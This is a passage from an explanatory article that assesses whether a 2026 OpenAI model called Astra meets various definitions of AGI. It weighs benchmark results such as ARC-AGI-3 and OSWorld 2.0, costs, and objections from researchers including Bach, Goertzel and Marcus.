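*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more broadly, as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as an educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 70 narrow skills at the bottom.

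Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both did well on knowledge but scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Those totals predate Astra, but the results from autumn 2026 indicate where it would probably score higher. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which the definition tests only at the level of an educated adult, so Astra's FrontierMath score could not raise the total. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests an improvement in reasoning about new problems. Memory is harder to judge. Brockman says that letting a model write notes in a scratchpad has worked surprisingly well, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results confirm that it can retain what it learns during a game. But games are short, and neither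 harness tested whether the model would remember a colleague's preferences or a lesson from a failed project months later.

An overall percentage can also hide such a gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on forming new memories would score 90%, yet a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs. The total is useful for tracking progress, but whether a system matches an educated adult also depends on its lowest scores.

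### Has AGI already arrived?

Months before Astra's release, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence is competence across many fields, and they consider the evidence for that competence sufficient. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and a machine doesn't have to think the way people do. Their case is a form of the diagnostic version, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar one in 2023. Astra strengthens it because a single model can now also handle unfamiliar games and ordinary software.

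Joscha Bach objects that current models learn inefficiently. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less and would not need vast computing power for simple questions. OpenAI's use of more than 100,000 processors to train Astra supports his complaint. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against it, because the trained model learned new games from less experience than most people needed. Bach's standard is also higher than human level, so a system could fall short of it and still be as generally intelligent as a person. His objection therefore better supports the claim that researchers could build something much better than the claim that Astra is not AGI.

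Running Astra through the hidden games cost about $19,000 at its best setting, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. This difference in cost is separate from the question of capability, but it will affect who uses such a model.

Ben Goertzel argues that Astra lacks originality because it does nothing that he could not do himself. One reply is that Goertzel is a leading AI researcher, so a model that could match him across his work would already exceed most educated adults. Another is that in 2026 AI systems found mathematical proofs that had escaped specialists for decades. Models other than Astra produced the most famous of those proofs, although Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Goertzel's objection is stronger in fields such as fiction or philosophy, where no computer can check whether a new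 idea is good.

Gary Marcus objects that the models' abilities are too uneven. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. The list tests breadth, but some tasks are far beyond what a typical educated adult can do. Very few people could write that screenplay, so failing to write it would not distinguish Astra from almost any human.

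Recent evidence on video games favours the models. Besides Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. These games are turn-based, so the results don't show how well the models would do at games that demand quick reactions.

Poor reliability on everyday tasks is harder to reconcile with the claim. GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's old iTunes playlists to Spotify when he asked, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra is newer and better at using computers, so the anecdote may no longer apply. But Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the kind of work Halperin wanted done.

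A low score does not always mean that a model is weaker than people. Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with the help of tools, but the exam covers so many specialist subjects that no individual could come close to that score unaided. To establish that a model is worse than an educated adult at something, researchers need to give educated adults the same test, as ARC Prize did with members of the public.

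Before Astra's release, Brockman predicted in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that AGI would be "jagged", or uneven in ability, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra's computer-use results do not yet meet that description. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim that AGI has arrived by setting a lower bar, a first stage of AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could meet this standard and still be quite narrow, so the standard gives up the generality that the term was coined to describe.

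The case that AGI has arrived is therefore persuasive if the term means competence across a wide range of intellectual tasks, with some failures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a stricter standard, under which a system fails if it has even one serious weakness. Astra's main obstacles to meeting that standard are its memory over months and its reliability on long computer tasks, which the ARC-AGI-3 games do not test.
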